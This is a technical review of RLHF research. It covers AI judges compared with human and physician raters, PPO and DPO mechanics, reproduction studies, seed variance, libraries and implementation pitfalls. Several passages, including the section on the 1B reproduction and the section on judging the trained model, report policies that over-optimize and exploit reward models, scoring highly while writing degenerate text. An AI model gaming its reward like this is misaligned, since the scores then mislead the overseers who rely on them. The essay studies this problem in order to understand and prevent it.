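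Specialist fields are a harder test for AI labels. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to medical questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and a specialized tool called OpenEvidence. The three general models then judged the same pairs and generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. The company behind OpenEvidence ran the surveys, which is a reason for caution about the tool's win but matters less when comparing the AI judges with the physicians.

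The judges agreed much less about the other tools. The physicians ranked four tools on five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, which gives six pairs of tools to order for each quality, or 30 in total. The published correlations imply that Gemini matched the physicians on 22 of the 30, Claude on 19 and GPT-5.5 on only 12, while random rankings would match about 15. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on all five qualities. A panel combining the three judges matched only 14 of the 30.

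Some of these differences mean little, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy. The physicians also often disagreed with each other, with a weighted kappa between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the five qualities.

Other medical studies report higher agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. But the result can depend heavily on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. The first measure is lenient because any answer to a yes-or-no question matches at least one expert if two of them disagree.

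Narrow tasks are easier for AI labelers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did jobs such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list, and a clinician judged at least 95% of its positive findings correct. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that on complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. A better model might not raise the agreement rate much if physicians can't agree with each other.

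AI judges can also be much better at comparing models than at comparing individual answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked people and AI judges to rate traits such as deference in 300 samples of model behaviour. The correlation between human and AI ratings of single samples ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. It rose substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each model. Averages are enough to rank models, but RLHF trains on labels for individual answers.

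### Copied biases and cheap audits

Critics object that AI labels reproduce the biases of the people and models behind them. A language model learns from human writing, and often from earlier raters' choices, so it may favour confident or flattering answers as people do. Lee and colleagues warn that training could amplify such biases. AI judges also have their own biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that the order of the answers affects their choices and that they favour text they wrote or text that seems familiar.

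Switching to another model doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues tested four AI set-ups, using two different models, on TikTok comments. When the comments discussed border control, all four set-ups flagged hostility more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall results, but a developer who compared the AI labels only with each other could have missed the problem.

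Combining several judges has the same limit. It reduces the quirks of individual judges but not the biases they share, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training with rubrics. The paper also warns against discarding answers that judges disagree on, because one judge may have spotted a safety problem that the others missed.

Supporters of AI feedback can reply that its biases are at least consistent and cheap to find. A developer can test for order bias by swapping the two answers and asking the model again. In Lee and colleagues' test, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging the two judgements removes much of this bias. The test requires no human labels, and running it on 10,000 pairs would cost about $110 at the middle price estimate above.

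Correcting an AI rater can be cheap too. When GPT-5.2 answered one broad question about each TikTok comment, it flagged 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile to immigrants. When it answered the two narrower questions instead, the share fell to 34%, almost the same as among human raters. Relabelling the whole dataset with the new questions cost about another $28. Changing the instructions for human raters would mean retraining them and paying for every label again.

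However, consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, even the best AI judge was no closer to the human scores than two trained raters were to each other on three of four sets of essays. The paper concludes that the AI judges are "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Scoring an essay repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong score. Lee and colleagues even found that averaging 16 attempts by PaLM 2, with some randomness in its reasoning, lowered its agreement with people from 78% to between 73% and 76%.

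The reply is therefore convincing for biases that a developer can test for by changing the input, for example by reordering the answers. A preference for confident mistakes is harder to find because someone has to know which answers are wrong. An audit can also go out of date because companies change their models. Lee and colleagues caution that their own results may not be exactly reproducible for this reason.

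### What people still do

People still write the instructions that AI raters follow, and often have to discover what those instructions should be. Hakimi and colleagues switched from a single broad question to two questions because their human raters had barely agreed on the broad one in a pilot (kappa = 0.175). The change later made GPT-5.2 more accurate at the task.

People also check some of the AI's labels, often only those in which it has low confidence. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which this approach cut costs by 50% to 96%. But it can miss confident mistakes, and training on AI labels may produce more of them. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels. Developers should therefore also check some labels at random. Reviewers shouldn't see the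 AI's choice first, because *Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that people tend to defer to it and don't work any faster.

Finally, people judge the trained model, because label quality doesn't reliably predict how good the model will be. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels produced with different instructions. One predicted human choices 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, but people preferred the summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate one 59% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test is not always the best source of rewards. In one of its experiments, a policy trained with an AI judge reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 as training continued.

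An AI judge can track such changes, but if it shares the biases of the AI that supplied the labels, it may rate highly a policy that has learned to exploit them. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, AI judges preferred the trained policy to its starting version in 57% to 62% of comparisons. Human judges, by majority vote, preferred it in 51% and called more ties. Human evaluation at this stage needs far fewer judgements than training does. Lee and colleagues had three people rate the answers to each of about 2,000 prompts, whereas the human-labelled dataset for their summarization task alone contained 92,000 comparisons.

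## Attempts to reproduce published RLHF results

Two teams can train very different models from the same labels, because the training code also affects the result. Researchers have studied this by trying to reproduce published work, most thoroughly OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. OpenAI's team used PPO, which has many more components than ordinary training.

### One PPO update

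PPO works in short cycles. In each cycle, the reward model scores a batch of the policy's answers, and the program then subtracts the KL penalty token by token.

One score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens earned it. PPO therefore trains a value model, or critic, to predict at each token how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. The program compares each prediction with what happened next:

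surprise(t) = reward(t) + V(t + 1) − V(t)

V(t) is the reward that the value model expects from token t onwards, and V(t + 1) is its prediction one token later. A positive surprise means that the answer went better than expected. The advantage of a token adds its own surprise to the later ones, which count for less and less:

advantage(t) = surprise(t) + λ × surprise(t + 1) + λ² × surprise(t + 2) + …

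With λ at 0.95, a common setting, an unexpected score at the end of a 53-token summary gets only 7% of its full weight at the first token. The value model therefore has to learn which openings lead to good scores.

The program then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, by maximizing this quantity:

objective = min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

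Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage. Once training raises that probability to 12%, ρ is 1.2 and raising it further doesn't increase the objective. The program usually goes over the same batch several times, corrects the value model's predictions, and starts again with new answers.

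RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses four models at once. The policy and the value model change during training, while the reward model and a copy of the starting policy stay fixed. If each has 7 billion parameters stored in two bytes, the parameters alone fill 56 gigabytes, and training two of the models requires much more memory. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) saved memory by loading one model and storing the other three as small sets of changes to it. A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no value model because it compares several answers to the same prompt with each other.

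A coding mistake in RLHF training rarely stops the program. The policy is trained on text it generated, so a mistake in one batch also affects the next, but the reward may still keep rising.

### The open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt from scratch OpenAI's pipeline for training models to summarize Reddit posts, and published their code, models and training logs. They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's public data, which has 116,722 human summaries and 92,858 comparisons.

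Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data, so changing it shows how much of a result is due to chance. They used a single learning rate, 0.000003, throughout to make the work easier to repeat, whereas OpenAI had searched for good settings separately at each stage.

GPT-3.5 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Larger models won more often, as in OpenAI's paper, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of its comparisons. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also outperformed a 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

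Two of the four 1B runs failed badly. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, although both had a higher reward than the other two, even after the KL penalty. A developer who chose among the four runs by reward would therefore have picked one of the two worst. Their KL divergences were around 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, so the reward model's scores must have risen by more than that. Some of the summaries ran words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

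Some PPO runs collapsed, probably because the policies had over-optimized the reward models. The 1B reward models predicted human choices 62.8% of the time but agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The 6.9B reward models predicted human choices 68.9% of the time and agreed with GPT-3.5 on 76.7% of pairs. The accuracy of the 1B reward models barely changed between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so it could not be used to predict which PPO runs would collapse.

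The 80% win rate depends on GPT-3.5's judgments. OpenAI used human judges, so Huang and colleagues reproduced the trend with a different measure. The PPO models generally wrote longer summaries than models trained only on demonstrations, and longer summaries won more often. But the PPO models also did better at any given length, so length can't explain the whole gain.

### Coding choices that change the result

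Huang and colleagues describe 25 details of their implementation. The table covers six that can change the outcome. Only one of the six was tested with an ablation, which compares the results of training a model with and without one component.

| Choice | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| Separate tokens for padding and end of text | Advice with a reason |
| Dropout switched off | Advice with a reason |
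| Score read only at the end-of-text token | Follows from how the reward model is trained |
| Fixed score of −1 for unfinished answers | Guess about what OpenAI did, with a reason |
| Value model starts as a copy of the reward model | OpenAI's practice, supported by an earlier study |
| Reward whitening | Ablation |

Training programs add padding tokens to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and ignore the padding when they calculate the loss. Many programmers use the end-of-text token as padding. The program then also ignores the token that marks the real end of a text, so the model doesn't learn to stop generating.

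Using the same token for padding and end of text can also put the score in the wrong place. The reward model produces a number at every token, but its training makes only the last one meaningful. In one summary printed by Huang and colleagues, the number is 0.65 at the end-of-text token, 0.24 one token earlier and −1.83 two tokens earlier. Their program takes the score from the token just before the first padding token. If padding and end of text share a token, it takes the score from the last word or punctuation mark instead, and training would continue on meaningless scores.

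Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO calculates the probability of the same token more than once, and with dropout the results differ even if the model hasn't changed. If a token gets 10% the first time and 13% the second, the ratio ρ is 1.3, and PPO treats the policy as having already moved too far. The KL penalty becomes unreliable for the same reason.

OpenAI's released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token, as an earlier OpenAI project had done. This penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score above −1. The team shifts all scores so that the human summaries average 0, which helps. Even so, one finished summary from their 1B model before PPO scores −3.4, so early in training the policy could sometimes score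 higher by not finishing.

Reward whitening divides the rewards in a small batch by their standard deviation. In an ablation, models trained with it won fewer comparisons and wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well, so the lower win rate may reflect the judge's preference for longer summaries.

OpenAI's paper leaves some implementation details unclear. It reports that training covered a million summaries, but there were only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues had to guess that OpenAI reused them. They also report that the paper and the code differ on the random starting values of the reward model's last layer. The paper gives their spread as 1/(d + 1), where d is the model's internal width, while the code uses 1/√(d + 1).

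Huang and colleagues call the mismatch between the paper and the code a typo, but it may only be a difference in notation. If the paper's figure is a variance, as it usually is in this notation, its square root is the standard deviation used in the code. For a model of width 2,048, a programmer who mistook the variance for a standard deviation would start with values about 45 times too small.

### What stabilized PPO for other teams

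*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested many of PPO's components on a 7B Chinese-language model. With basic PPO, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 didn't rate the answers as better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that scored well, which couldn't be seen from the reward or loss. KL divergence, answer length and falling perplexity on the policy's own answers were better warning signs.

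| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No help |
| Normalizing rewards and cutting off extreme values | More stable for a while |
| KL penalty on each token | Stable over long training |
| Bonus for varied output | Could work, but very sensitive to settings and code |
| Training the value model before PPO starts | More stable |
| Skipping the demonstration stage | Failed |

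The KL penalty made the largest difference. Zheng and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.05, while Anthropic, which had found that it had little effect, used only 0.001. Zheng and colleagues combined the most useful components into a recipe called PPO-max, which stayed stable for 10,000 steps. For harmlessness in English, people preferred the resulting model in 62% of comparisons and the model before RLHF in 5%. For helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. But the team ran most of the component tests on a subset of its data and stopped them early. It also says it aimed for stability rather than the best final model.

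Whether the value model started as a copy of the reward model or of the demonstration-trained model made little difference, which weakens the case for one of Huang and colleagues' choices, at least for short answers. The value model may need more preparation when models reason at length. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), the policy's answers shrank drastically during PPO, and first training the value model to match the starting policy prevented this.

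Kutalev and Markoff normalized rewards with a running average and standard deviation, as Zheng and colleagues did in PPO-max, but training "often diverged suddenly". They had more success normalizing the advantages within each batch, which keeps the size of the updates roughly constant.

Normalizing advantages causes a problem late in training. Suppose three tokens have advantages of 2, −1 and −1. After normalization they become 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Advantages of 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01 become the same numbers, so PPO makes an equally large update when there is almost nothing left to learn. Kutalev and Markoff found that the model slowly got worse at this stage, and they had to stop early. Their final model improved on some kinds of task and declined on others. The two teams also used different models and data, so their different results don't show that either normalization method is better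 in general.

Lambert's experience suggests that the choice of PPO code matters even for a specialist team. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, he reports that his team gained 1.2 points after switching to a new PPO implementation with the same data. A much larger reward model of 70 billion parameters brought no reliable improvement.

### Training without the loop

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to avoid all this. It works backwards from the rule that full optimization multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). If the odds have changed by a known factor, the policy behaves as if the reward gap were β times the logarithm of that factor. Putting this implied gap into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

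loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)) − log(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x))])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the sympathetic reply to the panicking speaker 20 times as likely as at the start and the blunt reply half as likely. The term in square brackets is 3.0 + 0.7 = 3.7, and multiplying it by β gives an implied reward gap of 0.37. The policy therefore gives the rater's choice a probability of 59%, and the loss is 0.53. Further training would widen the reward gap.

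DPO needs two models instead of four, and the policy doesn't generate text during training. Developers don't have to prepare a value model, normalize advantages or make sure a score is read from the right token. DPO is mostly ordinary training on a fixed dataset, though the developer still has to choose β, the learning rate and the data.

The kind of comparisons used in training can matter more than their number. Kutalev and Markoff first ran DPO on about 200,000 comparisons of answers from other models. The new model beat the old one 57% to 43% but did worse on several kinds of task. They then pooled this data with a public dataset and kept only the pairs in which both answers resembled their own model's output. With these 380,000 pairs, the new model won 64% to 36% and declined slightly on two of ten kinds of task. A third dataset of only about 11,000 pairs, all generated by their own model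 and labelled unanimously by three raters, also produced a 64% to 36% win, with no declines. The training settings differed between the runs, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

Huang and colleagues found that the reward implied by DPO predicted human choices less accurately than a separate reward model did. This held for all three model sizes and all four seeds, with both methods trained on the same data in the same order. One reason they suggest is that a reward model can change its score easily, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. With their β of 0.05, a gap of 1.2 in implied reward requires the odds to change by a factor of about 26 billion, or 2.2 per token over a 30-token summary. However, they tried only one β and one learning rate, and a less accurate reward doesn't always produce a worse policy.

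### PPO and DPO compared

The newest controlled comparison builds on Huang and colleagues' work. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2026) rebuilt the 1B summarization set-up and added a safety task with a 7B model. They calculated the highest reward any method could reach at a given KL divergence, then measured how close PPO, GRPO and DPO came.

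A policy's KL divergence from the original model limits how much reward it can gain. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the ideal policy picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73, and its KL divergence is 0.11. No policy with that divergence can gain more than 0.23. For real models, the researchers estimated the limit from 10,000 answers per prompt.

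All three training methods, including the complex PPO algorithm, fell far below the best possible result at every KL divergence tested, even though the researchers searched widely for good settings and reported only each method's best run. Generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to the best possible result, but at the highest divergences it took almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

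The comparison can't show whether PPO or DPO gives people better answers. It measures success by the reward model's score, which PPO and GRPO train on directly and DPO doesn't use. The summarization task also uses a 1B reward model, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 less often than chance.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares the trained models on a range of tasks, from mathematics to role play. PPO scored 4.94 and DPO 4.70 on SmolLM-3B, but on Llama-3.2-3B PPO scored 6.23 and DPO 6.45. On a third model they were almost equal, at 7.37 and 7.39. All of these scores were close to those of the same models before training. ORPO, a method related to DPO, did as well as DPO on SmolLM but scored only 2.12 on the Llama model.

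Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 experiments in a single codebase, which removes differences between implementations. The models solved school maths problems with known answers, and Li built the preference pairs from the models' own attempts. The results therefore come from automatic checks, not human feedback. They also don't include PPO. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) had compared 17 algorithms across 3,500 runs in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, but according to Li they used models of only one size.

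Li trained the original DPO and 19 variants on a 1.5B model, with five seeds each. None of the variants was significantly better than the original after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO, the method that collapsed on Llama, came first here, but even its lead of 4.1 points was not significant. The test could detect only large differences, so the finding rules out dramatic improvements but not smaller, useful ones.

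The ranking of SimPO and DPO changed with model size. SimPO scored about 10 points below DPO at 1.5B parameters and two points above it at 7B. Some of these differences came from answer formatting. Before training, a 3B model scored 62.9% when the grader accepted any format, but 10.7% when it required the expected one.

### How much one run differs from the next

A comparison is convincing only if the difference between methods is larger than the difference between two runs of the same method. Several recent papers report the difference between runs, for image questions (*PRIOR*, 2026), machine-learning tasks (*MLToolBench*, 2026), programming (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026) and questions that require searching the web or documents (*SD-Search*, 2026). All of them grade models against known answers or with automatic checks.

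| Study | Model size | Seeds | Standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRIOR* | 7B | 3 | 0.2 or 1.1, depending on the starting model |
| *MLToolBench* | 35B | 3 | 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | 3 | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | 3 | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *SD-Search* | 3B | 5 | 0.8 |
| Li, DPO | 1.5B | 3 | 0.6 |

These runs were much more repeatable than Huang and colleagues' 1B runs, but that is weak evidence about RLHF. A reliable automatic check leaves the policy little to exploit, whereas with a reward model trained on human choices, one run can learn to write good summaries and another to write text without spaces. RLHF experiments also need several seeds, but their results may not vary by the same amount.

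Even if the standard deviation between runs is only one point, two runs of identical code will differ by at least 1.2 points about 40% of the time. Lambert's gain from new PPO code could therefore be luck, although an average over several benchmarks probably varies less. With four runs of each version, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. *What Broke & Why* similarly advises that a two-point gain from reinforcement learning isn't defensible with one seed.

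The usual error bars cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), they were ±3.4 points on a 1,000-question benchmark, and the variation between runs was about twice as large.

DPO avoids the randomness of generating new answers, but its runs can still differ. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that the gap training opened between chosen and rejected answers ranged from 152 to 2,219 across four seeds after 1,000 steps. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a better or worse model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which uses DPO to train a model to describe its own internal activity, reports a gain of 0.089 with a standard deviation of only 0.010 over five seeds. It measures each gain against a starting model with the same seed, which removes some of the variation.

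Repeating an experiment with different seeds is useful only if the software uses them. In Li's first experiments, DPO scored exactly 51.18% on the 1.5B model with three different seeds. The component that shuffles the data used seed 0 by default, and Li's code didn't change it. After the fix, the average was 49.08%, so the original score had been about two points too high.

The bug also affects Li's other conclusions. For 12 of the 20 DPO variants, all five runs ended with identical losses, yet the paper reports a spread in accuracy for every variant. Identical models should have given identical answers under the paper's test procedure, so it isn't clear what the spread measures. Li repeated runs with working seeds only at 1.5B and 3B, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B is based on effectively one run of each. That lead is smaller than the four-point difference between two DPO runs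 at 3B.

Repeating runs is cheap for small models. Li puts the cost of all 240 experiments at about $705. But if the ranking of methods changes with model size, a developer can't rely on small models to choose a method for a large one, and repeating the large run several times may cost more than the labels did.

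## How software, labelling procedures and disclosure differ

As of 2026, RLHF still has no standard software library for the training steps, which is a common complaint. Several mature libraries exist, so a new team no longer has to write its own. But two teams that both report results for "PPO" may have run different calculations, because the name doesn't specify every detail of the algorithm and each library implements the rest in its own way.

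### The main open libraries

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announced the first version of the TRL library with a formal promise of stability and compared it with eight other libraries. The table gives figures from 31 March 2026 for four of the nine libraries.

| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Training on comparisons without reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
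| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | DPO and many relatives | PPO, GRPO and others |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 | None | PPO, GRPO and others |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | DPO and two relatives, through TRL | PPO, through TRL |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | DPO | PPO, GRPO and others |

LLaMA-Factory has by far the most stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub), but TRL has more than 100 times as many downloads. Download counts include automatic installations and exclude installations from source code. Some of TRL's downloads come from tools that depend on it, such as Unsloth and Axolotl. LLaMA-Factory also depends on TRL, so TRL is closer to a common standard than its star count indicates.

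TRL covers more than 75 training methods and runs on a single graphics chip. verl, from ByteDance, is harder to set up, but its users have trained models with 671 billion parameters. OpenRLHF is also designed for large clusters. Anyscale's *open source rl libraries for llms* describes OpenRLHF as one of the earliest popular libraries for RLHF and says it influenced many later ones.

Hugging Face promises stability for only part of TRL, which includes reward models, DPO, GRPO and training on demonstrations. Its manual page *PPO Trainer* lists PPO as experimental. Experimental code can change without the usual warnings, so a team that builds on TRL's PPO may have to rewrite its own program after an update.

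Large-scale libraries are more alike in how they use hardware. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveys 16 libraries, including verl, and reports that all of them put text generation and training on separate chips so that neither waits for the other. Eight use Ray, a system for coordinating programs across many machines. Hugging Face describes the shared design as independent convergence, but it chose libraries that already followed this design, so the survey can't show how common it is.

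Separate chips help most when answers are long. By Hugging Face's figures, a 32-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip takes about 3.7 hours to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each. At the speed Hugging Face gives for a 7-billion-parameter model, 512 answers of 53 tokens, the default length in TRL's PPO code, would take about four seconds.

### HybridFlow and its speed tests

verl is the open-source version of HybridFlow, a research system from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HybridFlow*, wanted to make RLHF programs both easier to change and faster to run.

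Earlier RLHF systems ran a separate program for each of PPO's four models, and each program contained the code for exchanging data with the others. A programmer who changed one model therefore had to change the code of every model connected to it. In HybridFlow, one central program directs the broad steps, such as generating answers with the policy and scoring them with the reward model. The chips that hold each model then coordinate the detailed calculations among themselves. The main PPO program takes eight lines, and five more turn it into Safe RLHF, which adds a second scoring model for safety.

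The speed comes mainly from arranging the models better across chips. With eight chips, training a 7-billion-parameter policy may work best when the policy is split across all eight. Generating text is often faster with four copies, each split across two chips, because the chips spend less time idle. The program therefore has to rearrange the policy's parameters in every cycle. HybridFlow chooses the two layouts so that each chip already holds some of the parameters it needs next, which cut rearranging time by 55% on average.

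Sheng and colleagues compared HybridFlow with three other systems on up to 128 Nvidia A100 chips. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and measured how many tokens each system processed per second. The table shows the results for PPO.

| Compared with | Average speed-up | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25 times | 5.93 times |
| DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67 times | 7.84 times |
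| NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52 times | 20.57 times |

At the average speed-up, a run that needed $10,000 of computing with OpenRLHF would have needed about $3,100 with HybridFlow. But the advantage varied a lot, and for 7-billion-parameter models on 128 chips, HybridFlow was only 1.68 times as fast as OpenRLHF. HybridFlow's very large gains over NeMo-Aligner came mostly because NeMo-Aligner's generation code did not store earlier calculations for reuse, so generation took up to 81% of its running time.

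A developer can't rely on these tests to choose a library in 2026. The HybridFlow paper tested 2024 versions of the other systems, and OpenRLHF was still receiving updates in March 2026. The paper also fixed every answer at 1,024 tokens, whereas real answers vary in length. It measured only speed, so the tests don't show whether the four systems would have produced equally good policies.

### One algorithm name, several calculations

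The KL penalty shows how settings differ under one name. In TRL, its strength, β, defaults to 0.05 for PPO and 0 for GRPO, so GRPO runs without a penalty unless the user adds one. Hugging Face's manual page *GRPO Trainer* justifies this default by citing studies in which the penalty wasn't essential. Even for the same GRPO code, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives one recipe with a β of 0.001 and another with 0.

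The default β of 0, which turns off the KL penalty, makes sense for mathematics but is risky for RLHF. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. An automatic check of a maths answer doesn't need this protection because it stays accurate however much the policy changes. A developer who switches from automatic checks to a reward model but leaves β at 0 is training without a safeguard against over-optimization.

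Two programs with the same β can still calculate the penalty differently. TRL's PPO code offers two formulas:

k1 = log(π / π₀)

k3 = π₀ / π − 1 − log(π₀ / π)

Here π is the current probability of a token and π₀ is its probability in the starting model. If training doubles a token's probability from 10% to 20%, k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19. If the probability instead falls from 20% to 10%, k1 is −0.69, which acts as a small bonus, while k3 is 0.31. The formulas give the same average over many tokens generated by the current policy, but can give very different penalties for a single answer.

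Implementations also differ in how they set up PPO's value model. Huang and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model, while TRL requires the user to supply one. The value model can also differ in size from the policy. Sheng and colleagues ran some speed tests with a 13-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter value model.

Code based on a published recipe can depart from it. TRL's PPO code follows Huang and colleagues' paper, in which unfinished answers get a fixed score of −1, but it can instead subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished answer that the reward model scores at 3 would end up with 2, which may still be higher than a finished answer's score.

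### Dividing by the length of the answer

Every library has to combine token losses into one number, and how it does this affects how long the answers become. The original version of GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. If the policy writes two bad answers, one with 10 tokens and one with 100, and each has an advantage of −1, each token of the short answer gets ten times the penalty of each token of the long one.

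| How the program averages | Penalty per token, 10-token answer | Penalty per token, 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then across answers | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Across all tokens together | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Total divided by a fixed length of 100, then by the number of answers | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The first method also gives tokens in a short good answer a larger boost than those in a long one. Training therefore favours short good answers and long bad ones. Averaging across all tokens gives tokens in the two answers here equal weight, but a token still counts for less in a batch that contains long answers. Dividing by a fixed length removes that effect too.

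Zichen Liu and colleagues found the first kind of averaging, which divides by the length of the answer, in all five open PPO programs they examined, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The published formula for PPO doesn't include this division. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from the original training on web text, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

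They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. *RL in Name Only* (2025) also reports that GRPO makes answers longer, and that training on wrong answers contributes significantly.

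The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the averaging, because Dr. GRPO also removes the step in which ordinary GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. With a reward model, this division can turn a trivial difference in score into a large difference in advantage. If the policy writes two answers to a prompt, they get the same two advantages whether their scores are 1.40 and 0.20 or 1.40 and 1.38.

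The 2025 finding led some libraries to change their code, but they still differ. TRL now averages across all tokens by default, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses a similar correction. Swift's *Loss Types*, a manual page for another library, still describes averaging within each answer as the standard GRPO loss. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* warns that one option's result can depend on how many answers each chip processes at once. If that number is one, the option matches the original GRPO averaging. A team that reduces that number to fit a smaller chip could therefore change the training rule unintentionally.

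None of these experiments used human feedback, but the problem could easily mislead people who study human feedback. Models often write longer answers after RLHF, and researchers tend to attribute this to raters or reward models that favour length. Some of the increase may come from the averaging instead. Testing this would require training policies on the same human comparisons with each kind of averaging.

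### When generation and training software disagree

Most large training runs use one program, such as vLLM, to generate answers quickly and another to update the policy. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers at different points and add them in a different order, so they can give different probabilities to the same token.

Suppose vLLM generates a token with a probability of 10%, and the training program gives the same token 12%. PPO divides a token's current probability by its probability when the policy generated the answer. If the training program recalculates the older probability itself, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.12 = 1, which doesn't show the disagreement. If it uses vLLM's figure, the ratio is 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2, which is PPO's usual upper limit, even though training hasn't changed the policy yet.

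*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether such disagreements can ruin a training run on their own. The researchers built a generation program whose probabilities exactly matched those of the training program, and compared it with vLLM. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 with vLLM, but rose to 0.753 with matching probabilities.

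Ordinary monitoring can miss the problem. In another of their experiments, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while the usual estimates of how far each update had moved the policy looked normal. A developer who saw only the falling reward could easily blame the learning rate or the data.

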